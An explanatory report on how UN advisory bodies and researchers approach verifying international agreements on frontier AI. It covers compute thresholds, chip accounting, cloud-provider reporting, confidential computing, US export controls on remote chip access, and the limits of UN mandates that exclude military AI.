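# How UN advisers and expert panels approach the verification of AI agreements

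## What it means to verify an AI commitment

Verification is how one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is keeping a commitment, usually by being able to detect violations. Diplomats and scientists developed it for treaties on nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons. Since 2023, a small number of researchers have been asking how it might work for limits on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that are about as capable as the most advanced ones, or more so. Scientific advisers to the United Nations joined them in 2025.

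States have a strategic interest in verification because a government may accept limits on a risky technology only if its rivals do too. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating, yet each has a reason to cheat. Cooperation can last if the players expect to keep meeting and each can tell when the other has cheated. The history of arms control roughly fits this pattern. States would not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verifying it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues think AI may be strategically important enough for states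 to want a great deal of certainty that others are complying.

Suppose two states, A and B, promise each other not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP. Training is the process of making a model from data. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number it uses. Here, 10^27 FLOP is the agreement's compute threshold, the amount of computing above which the rule applies. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the AI industry's computing power, puts the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the agreement would still allow a run about twice as large.

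### Monitoring, evaluation and enforcement

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook for arms-control officials from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying. Monitoring is the information-gathering part of this process. If A's inspectors install cameras in one of B's data centres and count the AI chips (specialised processors for training and running large models), they are monitoring. To verify, they must also compare the count with what B declared, add whatever else they know, and decide whether B is complying.

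Evaluation means testing what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A verifier may need evaluations, but good tests alone are not enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that someone could have a perfect set of tests but no way to run them confidentially, or might not know that a hidden model exists. The promise between A and B involves no evaluation, since it concerns only size.

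Enforcement is the response to a breach. In the nuclear field, separate institutions handle checking and enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for American controls on chip sales, with an investigation after any sign of a violation and a penalty only if the investigation confirms it. Hardware can combine checking and enforcement, as when a chip refuses to run forbidden work. This gives a lot of power to whoever controls the mechanism, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

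The meaning of "AI verification" varies. Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, use the term only for treaty obligations and focus on machines such as military drones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) applies it to a wide range of claims about how developers build and use AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, closely follows the Board's paper.

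### What verification is for

UNIDIR gives verification three purposes: to detect violations, to deter them, and to let a party that complies show that it does.

Verification has to detect a violation early enough for the other parties to respond. UNIDIR's test for an arms treaty is whether its verification system has a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation while they can still act. A large AI training run takes months. If party A learns halfway through that party B is on course to pass an agreed limit of 10^27 FLOP, A can protest, threaten, or start a run of its own, but if A learns a year later, B will already have the model.

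Verification can deter cheating even if it is not certain to detect it. A state that is thinking of cheating cannot know whether or when others will notice, and its doubts grow as they gain more separate sources of information. But a panel of government experts, whose report appears in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), concluded that verification deters only if a breach has clear and assured consequences.

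The third purpose matters to honest parties, because if B is keeping its promise and A suspects otherwise, B benefits from a recognised way to prove it. UNIDIR also warns that a cheating state could submit to inspection in order to be declared compliant. Passing an inspection is therefore strong evidence of compliance only if the inspection was likely to catch cheating.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

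A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, software passes examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, repeating this until the network performs well. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

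Harack and colleagues list three basic ingredients. Data is the text, images or other material in the training examples. Algorithms are the code that turns data into a model. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run the model, and by extension the hardware that supplies it. After the initial training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further to shape its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

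The compute comes from AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres and connect so that they can work on one job. Analysts express the total in equivalents of a standard chip, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. It rented nearly all of that hardware from cloud companies. So a list of who owns the chips in a country does not show who is training models on them.

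Most proposals for verification start from chips because people can copy data and algorithms freely, whereas a chip is a physical object in one place. Chips are still harder to trace than uranium, because nuclear material is radioactive and sets off detectors at a border. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that AI chips have no similar property that inspectors could detect.

### Why a look inside a data centre settles little

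An inspector in one of B's data centres cannot tell by looking whether the chips are training a forbidden model, training a permitted one or serving customers. Training and inference both consist of enormous amounts of similar arithmetic, and an operator can switch the same chips between them by loading different software. Companies routinely need both. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and development, which includes training.

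An inspector who knew that the chips were training a model would still not know whether the run broke the rule. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how much training a single site could do in one month, using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as the unit. With the same building and chips, the operator could spend that month training twenty separate models of that size or one model twenty times as large.

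Metering the power that chips draw helps somewhat, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that it would be difficult to tell permitted from forbidden work by such outside measurements if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic. They find it very hard to distinguish types of work reliably even with ample data on how the hardware is running and nobody hiding anything. Baker and colleagues say it is a large leap from locating a data centre to determining its use, and much of the research on verification is about how to do this.

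### The claims an agreement might contain

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and counts up to a hundred policies in a single source. Even so, most of what a verifier would have to establish falls under five headings.

| Kind of claim | A commitment that depends on it | Why it is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips a party has, and where | Each state declares all its AI chips | Inspectors can count declared chips, but they do not know where to look for the others |
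| What the chips compute | No training run above 10^27 FLOP | Permitted and forbidden work use the same machines |
| What a model can do | No release of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon | One demonstration proves an ability, and nothing so simple proves its absence |
| What safety steps a developer took | Developers run agreed tests before a wide release and fix what they find | The developer keeps the records |
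| How people use a model | No use of frontier models for certain military tasks | Much of the use happens out of public view, and some of it needs few chips |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report, uses three headings: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Baker and colleagues merge the categories further. They argue that for large-scale AI, rules on safety testing, disclosure and even military use pose much the same problem, which is to identify the models, data and code that a party actually used so that a verifier can test them. Looking at the products a company sells would not be enough, because a state could run a disinformation operation or a cyberattack with a model that it never offers to the public.

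The promise between A and B belongs in the second row of the table, but nobody can check it without the first. A would need to know the following about B, and B the same about A:

- how many AI chips B has, where they are, and who is renting them;
- whether B has any chips that it did not declare;
- what work the declared chips did, in enough detail to leave no room for a forbidden run;
- which pieces of work, at different sites or different times, went into the same model.

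The last item is there because developers can already spread one training run over several data centres, so a state could split a forbidden run into parts that each look small.

Undeclared chips raise an old difficulty because B can show its declared data centres to anyone but has no direct way to show that no others exist. Harack and colleagues think it helps somewhat that chips are finite. The more of B's known supply inspectors can account for in permitted work, the less B has left to cheat with, although secret chip production would make this calculation unreliable.

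How long A has to notice a violation depends on how much compute B can gather in one place. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both worked equally efficiently, a run that took one month at Colossus 2 would take about fourteen months at Horinger. If the United States and China made each other the same promise, Chinese inspectors would therefore have much less time to notice a violation than American inspectors would.

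A and B would also have to agree on what counts as training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and to extra computing while the model is in use. If the limit covered only the initial run, inspectors could correctly find that both states were complying while their models went on getting more capable. Scher and Thiergart accept that the size of a run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and use it partly because it is easier to analyse than a direct standard of safety.

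### Openness and secrecy

To convince A, B has to reveal something, and what it reveals may be worth stealing. An inspector who could copy a model's weights would have the product of the whole training run. The code and data contain trade secrets, and records of inference contain whatever users typed. The location of chips is also sensitive, because an army that depends on them will not want a rival to know where they are. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they study. Inspections have failed over this tradeoff before. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers planning an attack.

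How severe the tradeoff is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond the fact being verified, and how much the other side's intelligence services already know. It is worst between two rivals who deeply distrust each other. UNIDIR observes that in arms control, such parties often want the most certainty about each other while being anxious to limit intrusion into their own affairs.

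Arms inspections can limit what inspectors see through what UNIDIR calls managed access. A host may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty, switch off certain computers, or admit inspectors only to designated areas, sometimes chosen at random. The hope for AI is to do something similar electronically, using attestations, which are signed statements, produced by hardware or software, of what a machine is or what it ran. In a typical design, the chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign, say, a record of the program it loaded. The inspector can then check the signature without seeing the weights. But anyone who extracts the key can forge the statements, which is why Scher and Thiergart regard protecting it as the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

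Confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, runs agreed code on private inputs and reveals only the result. B could supply its training records and A its test, and both would learn only whether B had passed. This comes close to the ideal that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes, in which one side shows that it is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets safe. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and A and B would each have to assume that the other might try one.

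### Who is who

- The Scientific Advisory Board is the group of scientists that advises the UN Secretary-General, and its verification brief of June 2025 gives its members' independent views, not the UN's position.
- The Scientific Panel, in full the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in 2026.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a UN forum where governments and others discuss how to govern AI.
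- The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, coordinated the report by Harack and colleagues, whose authors also come from universities and policy institutes elsewhere.
- RAND, an American research organisation, employs three of the five authors of the report by Baker and colleagues.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the home of Scher and Thiergart's report, studies agreements that would halt or limit AI development.

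## The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief

The UN Scientific Advisory Board published its brief on verifying frontier AI on 13 June 2025, the same day as briefs on quantum computing and the biology of ageing. It has four pages of text and two of notes. It covers what a verifier could check, why compute is a good place to start, how states might require reports of large training runs, and which technologies might help.

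### How the Board produced it

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications* page, board members choose topics on the Secretary-General's advice, then consult supporting institutions and outside scientists. Fifteen experts took part in a roundtable for this brief. David Dalrymple, who attended the roundtable, and Nora Ammann reviewed the text. The Global Young Academy's account of the meeting, *GYA Alumni Maral Dadvar contributed to UN Policy Paper on Frontier AI*, mentions a debate over whether governing AI through compute was feasible. Many participants also wanted the UN to act as a neutral platform and coordinate verification. The brief does not record who doubted the compute approach or why.

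Disclaimers in three places separate the Board's assessment from the UN's position, and one of them applies specifically to the recommendations.

Several of the experts had written, or were writing, the other main reports on this subject. Benjamin Harack and Robert Trager co-wrote the Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. Mauricio Baker is the first author of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which proposes six layers of checks, and Aaron Scher co-wrote MIRI's report. The Board took its account of the purpose of verification from a draft of the Oxford report, and a note credits the Oxford group with developing part of the reporting proposal. The Board's case for compute closely follows *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which Trager and another participant, Miles Brundage, co-wrote. Because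 these documents are largely the work of one small research community, agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

### What a verifier could check

The Board lists four things that it considers possible to verify "today or in the near future":

- how much compute a developer has, and how it divides that compute between training and inference;
- where the compute is, roughly or precisely;
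- where the training data came from;
- whether the developer followed its protocols for testing a model's safety and reducing the risks.

These differ greatly in difficulty. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper that the Board cites, concluded that cloud providers (companies that rent out computing capacity) could probably estimate a customer's compute and recognise large training runs, mostly from information they already had. But a provider could not check which data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. One method for verifying training data existed, but it required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier. "Today" is therefore more accurate for the first item on the list than for the last two.

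The Board does not think anyone can reliably verify a model's inner workings for another party. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is not yet good enough for an inspector to tell whether a model has a dangerous ability or a hidden tendency, even with a complete copy of its weights. The Board returned to part of this problem in March 2026 with a brief on AI deception.

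The brief names four ways for a verifier to get evidence. One is a human-led audit, in which people from an institution examine a developer's records and systems. This requires access and some trust. Another is software that creates an audit trail that is hard to falsify. For example, a program could take a digital fingerprint of each training record and include the previous fingerprint in the next one, so that changing an old record would change every later fingerprint. This protects a record against later changes, but it does not prove that the record was true to begin with, or that the developer did not leave out a second run.

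Another method relies on hardware, using the chip or an attached device to attest to what the machine did. The last method is whistleblower protection. The brief gives it a single line, although an employee may be the only source for something a company never wrote down. It would probably work better in some states than in others, since a government secretly breaking an agreement is unlikely to protect the person who reveals it.

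Rules in the EU, the United States and China already require some form of self-reporting, but the Board says this cannot replace outside verification. It still expects any compute-based system to begin with self-reporting, cryptographic audit trails or both, because sophisticated on-chip mechanisms would take a few years to develop and install widely.

### Five reasons for relying on compute

The Board calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification and gives five technical reasons: it is necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. Events in 2025 and 2026 have supported some of these reasons better than others.

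Frontier models take enormous amounts of compute to train, and the Board says the amount had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. That is growth by a factor of about a million. The argument that AI development requires large amounts of compute still holds for the largest models, but it is weaker for smaller ones. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models could be dangerous with little compute, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A fixed reporting threshold also goes out of date as the largest runs grow. The Board's example of a run large enough to report is 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known run is already five times that.

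**Detectable.** Large-scale training needs thousands of chips, a large building and a great deal of electricity. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would occupy around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. That was a conspicuous amount of hardware at the time, but it is only about 3.5% of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. Data centres are still as easy to see, but a run that crosses the Board's threshold can now be a small part of the work in a large company's data centres.

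Compute is **excludable**, meaning that someone who controls a chip can keep others from using it. The Board adds that this makes compute politically contested, since some countries already restrict exports of it. Exclusion also depends heavily on the government of the day. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, relaxed its policy on sales to China of Nvidia's H200 (a more advanced chip than the H100) and of similar or weaker chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced BIS's presumption that it would refuse a licence with case-by-case decisions.

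In November it tightened the rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Enforcement is also a problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to a news digest, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The estimate has no independent confirmation. If it is about right, these chips draw nearly four-fifths as much power as all the hardware OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

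**Quantifiable.** This reason has held up well. Heim and colleagues describe a simple way to estimate how much computing a customer could have done:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak actually used × time

An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 34% of their peak, the rate Heim and colleagues assumed, 60,000 of them would do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so their estimate for a run of 10^26 leaves some margin. A provider can calculate this total from its billing records, and counters on the chips can make it more exact. The total can rule out a run above the threshold but cannot show that one took place, because the customer may have divided the time among many jobs.

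The Board says that AI chip production is concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of only a few firms. This is a strong advantage while it lasts, but governments also use this concentration against their rivals, which gives the rivals a reason to build their own supply chains. The American rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC, and Huawei already produces AI chips in China. Sastry and colleagues list such decoupling among the risks of governing AI through compute. If it continues, inspectors will have to account for chips from two supply chains, one of which may be controlled by the government they are checking.

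### Reporting through cloud providers

The most developed proposal in the Board's brief uses cloud providers as a checkpoint. It would work as follows:

1. A developer planning a training run above the threshold notifies its own government or a designated international body.
2. The developer asks a cloud provider for the capacity, and the provider checks that the notification exists.
3. If it does, the provider grants access. If not, the developer does not get the chips.

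States could add a licensing system under which only registered developers could rent capacity on this scale, leaving small customers unaffected. They could also limit this access to developers from participating countries, which would give other countries a reason to join.

The Board compares this to duties that other businesses already have, such as airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking identities to prevent money laundering. The United States had started to build a similar system for AI. A 2023 executive order required the government to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

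Heim and colleagues extend the checks to the period after the customer has received the chips. In their example, a provider first identifies which of its hardware could train a frontier model efficiently. It records data such as power use and the traffic between machines while known kinds of work run on that hardware, and uses the records to build a classifier. It then verifies the identity of each customer who wants the hardware, asks what the customer intends to do, and compares the answer with the classifier's output. If the two don't match or the output is uncertain, staff follow up. The provider would not need to read the customer's code.

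The Board calls its reporting scheme technically feasible. This seems right for the three steps above, since checking that a customer has filed a notification is mostly paperwork. It is harder to catch a developer that does not want to file, because it could split a model's training between providers and stay below the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues compare this to breaking up a bank transfer so that no single payment triggers a report. Providers could catch some of these cases by sharing information and by reporting how fast a customer is computing as well as the running total.

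Many frontier developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do. Google, for example, would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues think such companies would have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, and recommend more outside scrutiny of them and protection for whistleblowers.

The scheme is also harder to use between rival states. If the provider is in state B and answers to B's government, A has little more than B's word that no large run took place. Each side has reason to distrust the other's companies. Heim and colleagues cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese firms to help with intelligence work when told to, and the US government's use of a surveillance law in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. So the scheme looks most useful to a government overseeing its own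 industry, or to a group of allies. Rivals could use it to produce declarations, but they would need another way to check them.

### Capacity rented in another country

A developer can also avoid the checkpoint by renting chips from a provider in a country outside the agreement, since that provider has no duty to ask for a notification. The Board raises this as a way around methods that depend on where chips are or where their makers shipped them, but it is just as much of a problem for reporting.

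Chinese companies were already renting chips abroad on a large scale. BIS had said in opinions in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not legally buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent time on one in Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered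 Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips that other companies owned.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the gap. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing significant compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. The requirement applies worldwide. It also covers a later change of use, so an operator that imports chips for one customer cannot freely switch them to a Chinese one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get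 a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. By the formula given earlier, that many would need about twelve years to reach 10^26 operations. The American limit is therefore much stricter than the Board's example, and it applies to the capacity available to a customer, regardless of how the customer uses it. Operators must add together the capacity of linked data centres that share work, which prevents one obvious way of splitting a large order to stay under the limit.

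Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed, and so are recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

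The rule shows that a state can regulate providers far outside its borders as long as they depend on its chips. That addresses the Board's worry about other jurisdictions. But the rule is an export control, not an agreement. It requires checks on who the customer is, while the Board's scheme checks whether a customer has declared a large training run. It also gives China no assurance about what American companies are training.

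It could even make Chinese training harder to observe. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may move training to China and keep inference overseas. A training run in a rented data centre in Malaysia leaves billing records and power readings with a foreign company, while the records of a run in China stay in the country.

### Four technical options

The Board expects some states to resist verification because it might expose their secrets, and suggests four technologies that could reduce what they have to reveal.

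Confidential computing is the only one of the four that is already a standard feature of AI chips. Suppose A has a secret test for dangerous biological knowledge, and B has a secret model. They agree on a program that runs the test on the model and reports a score, and both sides read its code. B's machine loads the program into a protected area of its processors, known as a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program and signs that fingerprint. A and B each check that it matches the program they agreed on before they send in the test and the model, which are encrypted so that nothing outside the protected area can read them. The program then runs and reports the score.

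Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel. But when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated its use for proving facts about AI work in commercial operation. The Board thinks it can already support some forms of verification, but shares Scher and Thiergart's doubt that it would hold up against every state. In the example, B owns the building, has a government's resources, and can spend months taking its own machines apart. Ordinary cloud customers rarely face that threat from their provider.

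A second problem is that the score describes only the model B supplied. B could submit a harmless model and use another, and better chips would not prevent this. To rule it out, A would need evidence of what B's other machines are running.

Retrofitted devices could supply some of that evidence without new chips. The Board suggests power meters that detect tampering and monitors on the connections between chips. These devices would sign their readings, send them to the verifier and show that nobody had interrupted the readings. Because they measure from outside, they cannot show what a computation contains. A monitor might show that a group of chips exchanged far too little data to have trained one large model together, but not which data a model learned from or whether it passed a safety test.

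Next-generation chips could go further by building verification into the paths that code and data take through them. In principle, such a chip could attest to any property of a computation, or block a forbidden one, without revealing anything else. The Board says such a chip could "perhaps" withstand physical tampering by a state. Several governments would also have to audit the hardware and software before any of them could be confident that there was no back door, and the chips would take years to become common.

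The remaining option is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. This addresses the landlord problem, because neither side can take the machines apart alone. The Board does not give a limit for this option, but a neutral data centre can only verify the work that states bring to it. The Oxford report develops the idea of a neutral data centre in more detail.

### Why expert estimates range from two years to never

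Experts disagree widely about whether hardware could support verification between states. The Board reports views ranging from an estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, to "total impossibility". It does not say who held which view, how many experts were in between, or exactly what each was estimating, so the range is little help in judging the odds of success.

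Some of the disagreement could come from different assumptions about the attacker. Building a device that only has to resist tampering between regular inspections, in a room with cameras, is a fairly ordinary engineering project, but it is much harder to build one that a hostile state can keep for years and study in its best laboratories. Someone who wants proof that no such attack will ever work may reasonably call the task impossible. It may be possible, though, if the device only has to make an attack slow, expensive and likely to leave traces.

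The experts may also have had different checks in mind. Producing a signed power reading takes much less engineering than building a chip that can attest to any property of a training run. It also matters who makes the chips. An American company might produce a sound design in two years, but China would still have to believe that it contained no back door, and the United States would have to believe the same of Chinese chips. More engineering by either side on its own design would not necessarily convince the other.

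Existing chips also complicate the timeline. If every new AI chip carried the mechanism from some date, and the world's stock of AI compute doubled each year with nothing going out of use, three-quarters of the stock would have the mechanism after two years. The remaining quarter would be all the AI chips that existed on the starting date. An optimist and a pessimist who agree about the engineering could therefore give very different dates, because the optimist may count from the first new chips and the pessimist until the old ones no longer matter.

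The optimistic cost of tens of millions of dollars probably covers design and the start of production. Replacing or refitting the chips already in data centres would cost far more. But tens of millions is less than the hundreds of millions that developers now spend on a single leading AI system, so governments could afford to build prototypes and pay skilled teams to attack them. This would test the assumptions about engineering and attackers, but not whether rivals would trust each other's factories.

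## What other UN bodies have said about checking AI commitments

Nine months before the Scientific Advisory Board published its verification brief, another group of UN advisers considered whether the world needed an agency to check AI commitments and decided not to propose one. The General Assembly has since created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's first report does not discuss how one state could check another's promises. The Panel's mandate also excludes military AI, where rivals have the most reason to check on each other.

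### Why UN advisers did not propose an agency in 2024

In October 2023, the United Nations convened the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 members from 33 countries, for twelve months. The group was separate from the Scientific Advisory Board. Its terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timeline of an international AI agency. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the group concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. It also found little interest among member states in an expensive new organisation. It therefore concentrated on what the UN could realistically do within a year, and its proposals included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

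*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, describes what might justify a stronger institution later. Possible triggers include the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which the body did not see in the AI of 2024. The report's list of functions for a future agency includes verifying compliance with international obligations, monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, and investigating reports of misuse. It does not explain how the agency would do any of this, for instance whether its inspectors would count chips, test models or read developers' records.

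The Advisory Body recognised that AI moves so fast that a response might come too late if states wait for such signs. Verification adds to this problem because it takes a long time to prepare, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. If states founded an agency only after someone had built an uncontrollable system, the agency would start work without many of its tools. The Advisory Body suggested that experts keep watch in the meantime and that the future panel commission research on when an agency might be needed. That would give states some warning, but it would not produce any working verification equipment.

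The Advisory Body was also doubtful about copying the IAEA. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials and well-defined processes, and governments control much of the infrastructure, while the most powerful AI is spread across companies and states. The IAEA's bargain dealt with weapons that were "expensive to build and difficult to hide", and the Advisory Body expected weaponised AI to be neither. The Scientific Advisory Board's case for compute rests on frontier training being expensive and hard to hide, but it was describing a different activity. Training a frontier model from scratch takes a large data centre, whereas someone who already has the weights can adapt the model for a cyberattack with far less computing power. IAEA-style inspections therefore suit a limit on training runs much better than a ban on particular uses.

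The Advisory Body also considered some lighter arrangements. Industry and government experts develop safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, and airlines that want access to foreign markets have to meet them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, works without a treaty. Its members review one another, and a bad review damages a country's reputation. A similar arrangement might work for AI safety standards that most governments want their companies to meet. It would be weaker between military rivals, because a reviewer sees mostly what the other state chooses to show, and a damaged reputation matters little next to a large military advantage. The Advisory Body also pointed out that civilian and military uses are easy to separate for aircraft but not for general-purpose AI.

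### A mandate that excludes military AI

In 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and restricted both to "the non-military domain". The Panel assesses existing research on AI and reports every year, and governments discuss its findings in the Dialogue. The Panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Panel could say how well a method of verification works, for example, but could not tell governments to adopt it.

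The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) applied this restriction in its preliminary report, which left out military uses of AI, autonomous weapons, and military misuse of chemistry and biology. The report still covered misuse by criminals and other private actors.

The exclusion makes little difference to rules on how companies test their products, but it leaves a serious gap in agreements meant to calm rivalry between states. If states A and B limited their training runs because each feared that the other would gain a military advantage, checks that covered only civilian data centres would reassure neither. B could do the forbidden training at a military site, using the same chips and software, and inspectors at every civilian site would still correctly report no violation. To be worth much, the agreement would have to cover military data centres or at least account for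 the chips inside them.

The Panel could still do useful work on the civilian side. Methods for counting chips, or for checking a signed record of what the chips ran, work in much the same way at civilian and military sites. If the Panel assessed these methods for commercial frontier models, much of what it learned would also apply to military sites. But a state that wanted to avoid the subject could argue that any agreement resembling arms control belongs to the military domain, and the restriction's broad wording makes that argument plausible.

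The preliminary report shows how hard it is to separate military from civilian AI. It discusses at length the hacking abilities of frontier models, one of which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. The Panel notes that attackers and defenders can use the same ability, and an army's hackers could use it as easily as a bank's security staff.

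The UN deals with military AI separately. According to the UN Secretary-General's report *Current developments in science and technology* (2025), the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, and a group of government experts is working on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The report also mentions using digital tools to identify and monitor nuclear facilities, but this kind of verification would help states check nuclear commitments, not commitments about AI.

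A limit on frontier training does not fully fit either process, because the models are mostly commercial products but the concerns behind the limit are largely military. The Scientific Advisory Board can cover both the commercial and military aspects, because resolution 79/325 restricts only the Panel and the Dialogue. But the Board advises the Secretary-General, and member states have no obligation to discuss what it writes.

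### What the Scientific Panel reported in July 2026

The Scientific Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The Panel uses "AI verification" to mean assessing whether an AI system works as intended, which it calls an open challenge. The report does not cover inspections between states, declarations of chips or ways to detect a hidden training run, but several of its findings are still relevant to agreements between states.

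Computing power is concentrated in two countries. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover nine-tenths of that computing power. That should make a limit on compute easier to negotiate, although the other 191 UN members would have to rely on checks that the two countries had designed for each other. The figures leave out any secret clusters, and they count clusters by location, regardless of who rents them.

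The Panel also counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, ranging from binding laws to voluntary promises by developers. Their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some instruments include no way to measure them, and others track only what goes into a policy, not its results. The Panel warns that governance could become symbolic as a result.

The Panel wants to know whether rules such as a 10^27 FLOP limit make anyone safer, which is a different question from whether a party complied with them. It plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate them, which would be a good place to examine verification too. Its September 2026 brief was about AI agents.

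Checks on AI companies are weak even within countries. Developers set their own risk thresholds and largely design their own safety tests. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine, and concludes that assurance about AI safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers. This is also a problem for international agreements, because a government cannot vouch to a rival for its own companies' claims if it cannot check them.

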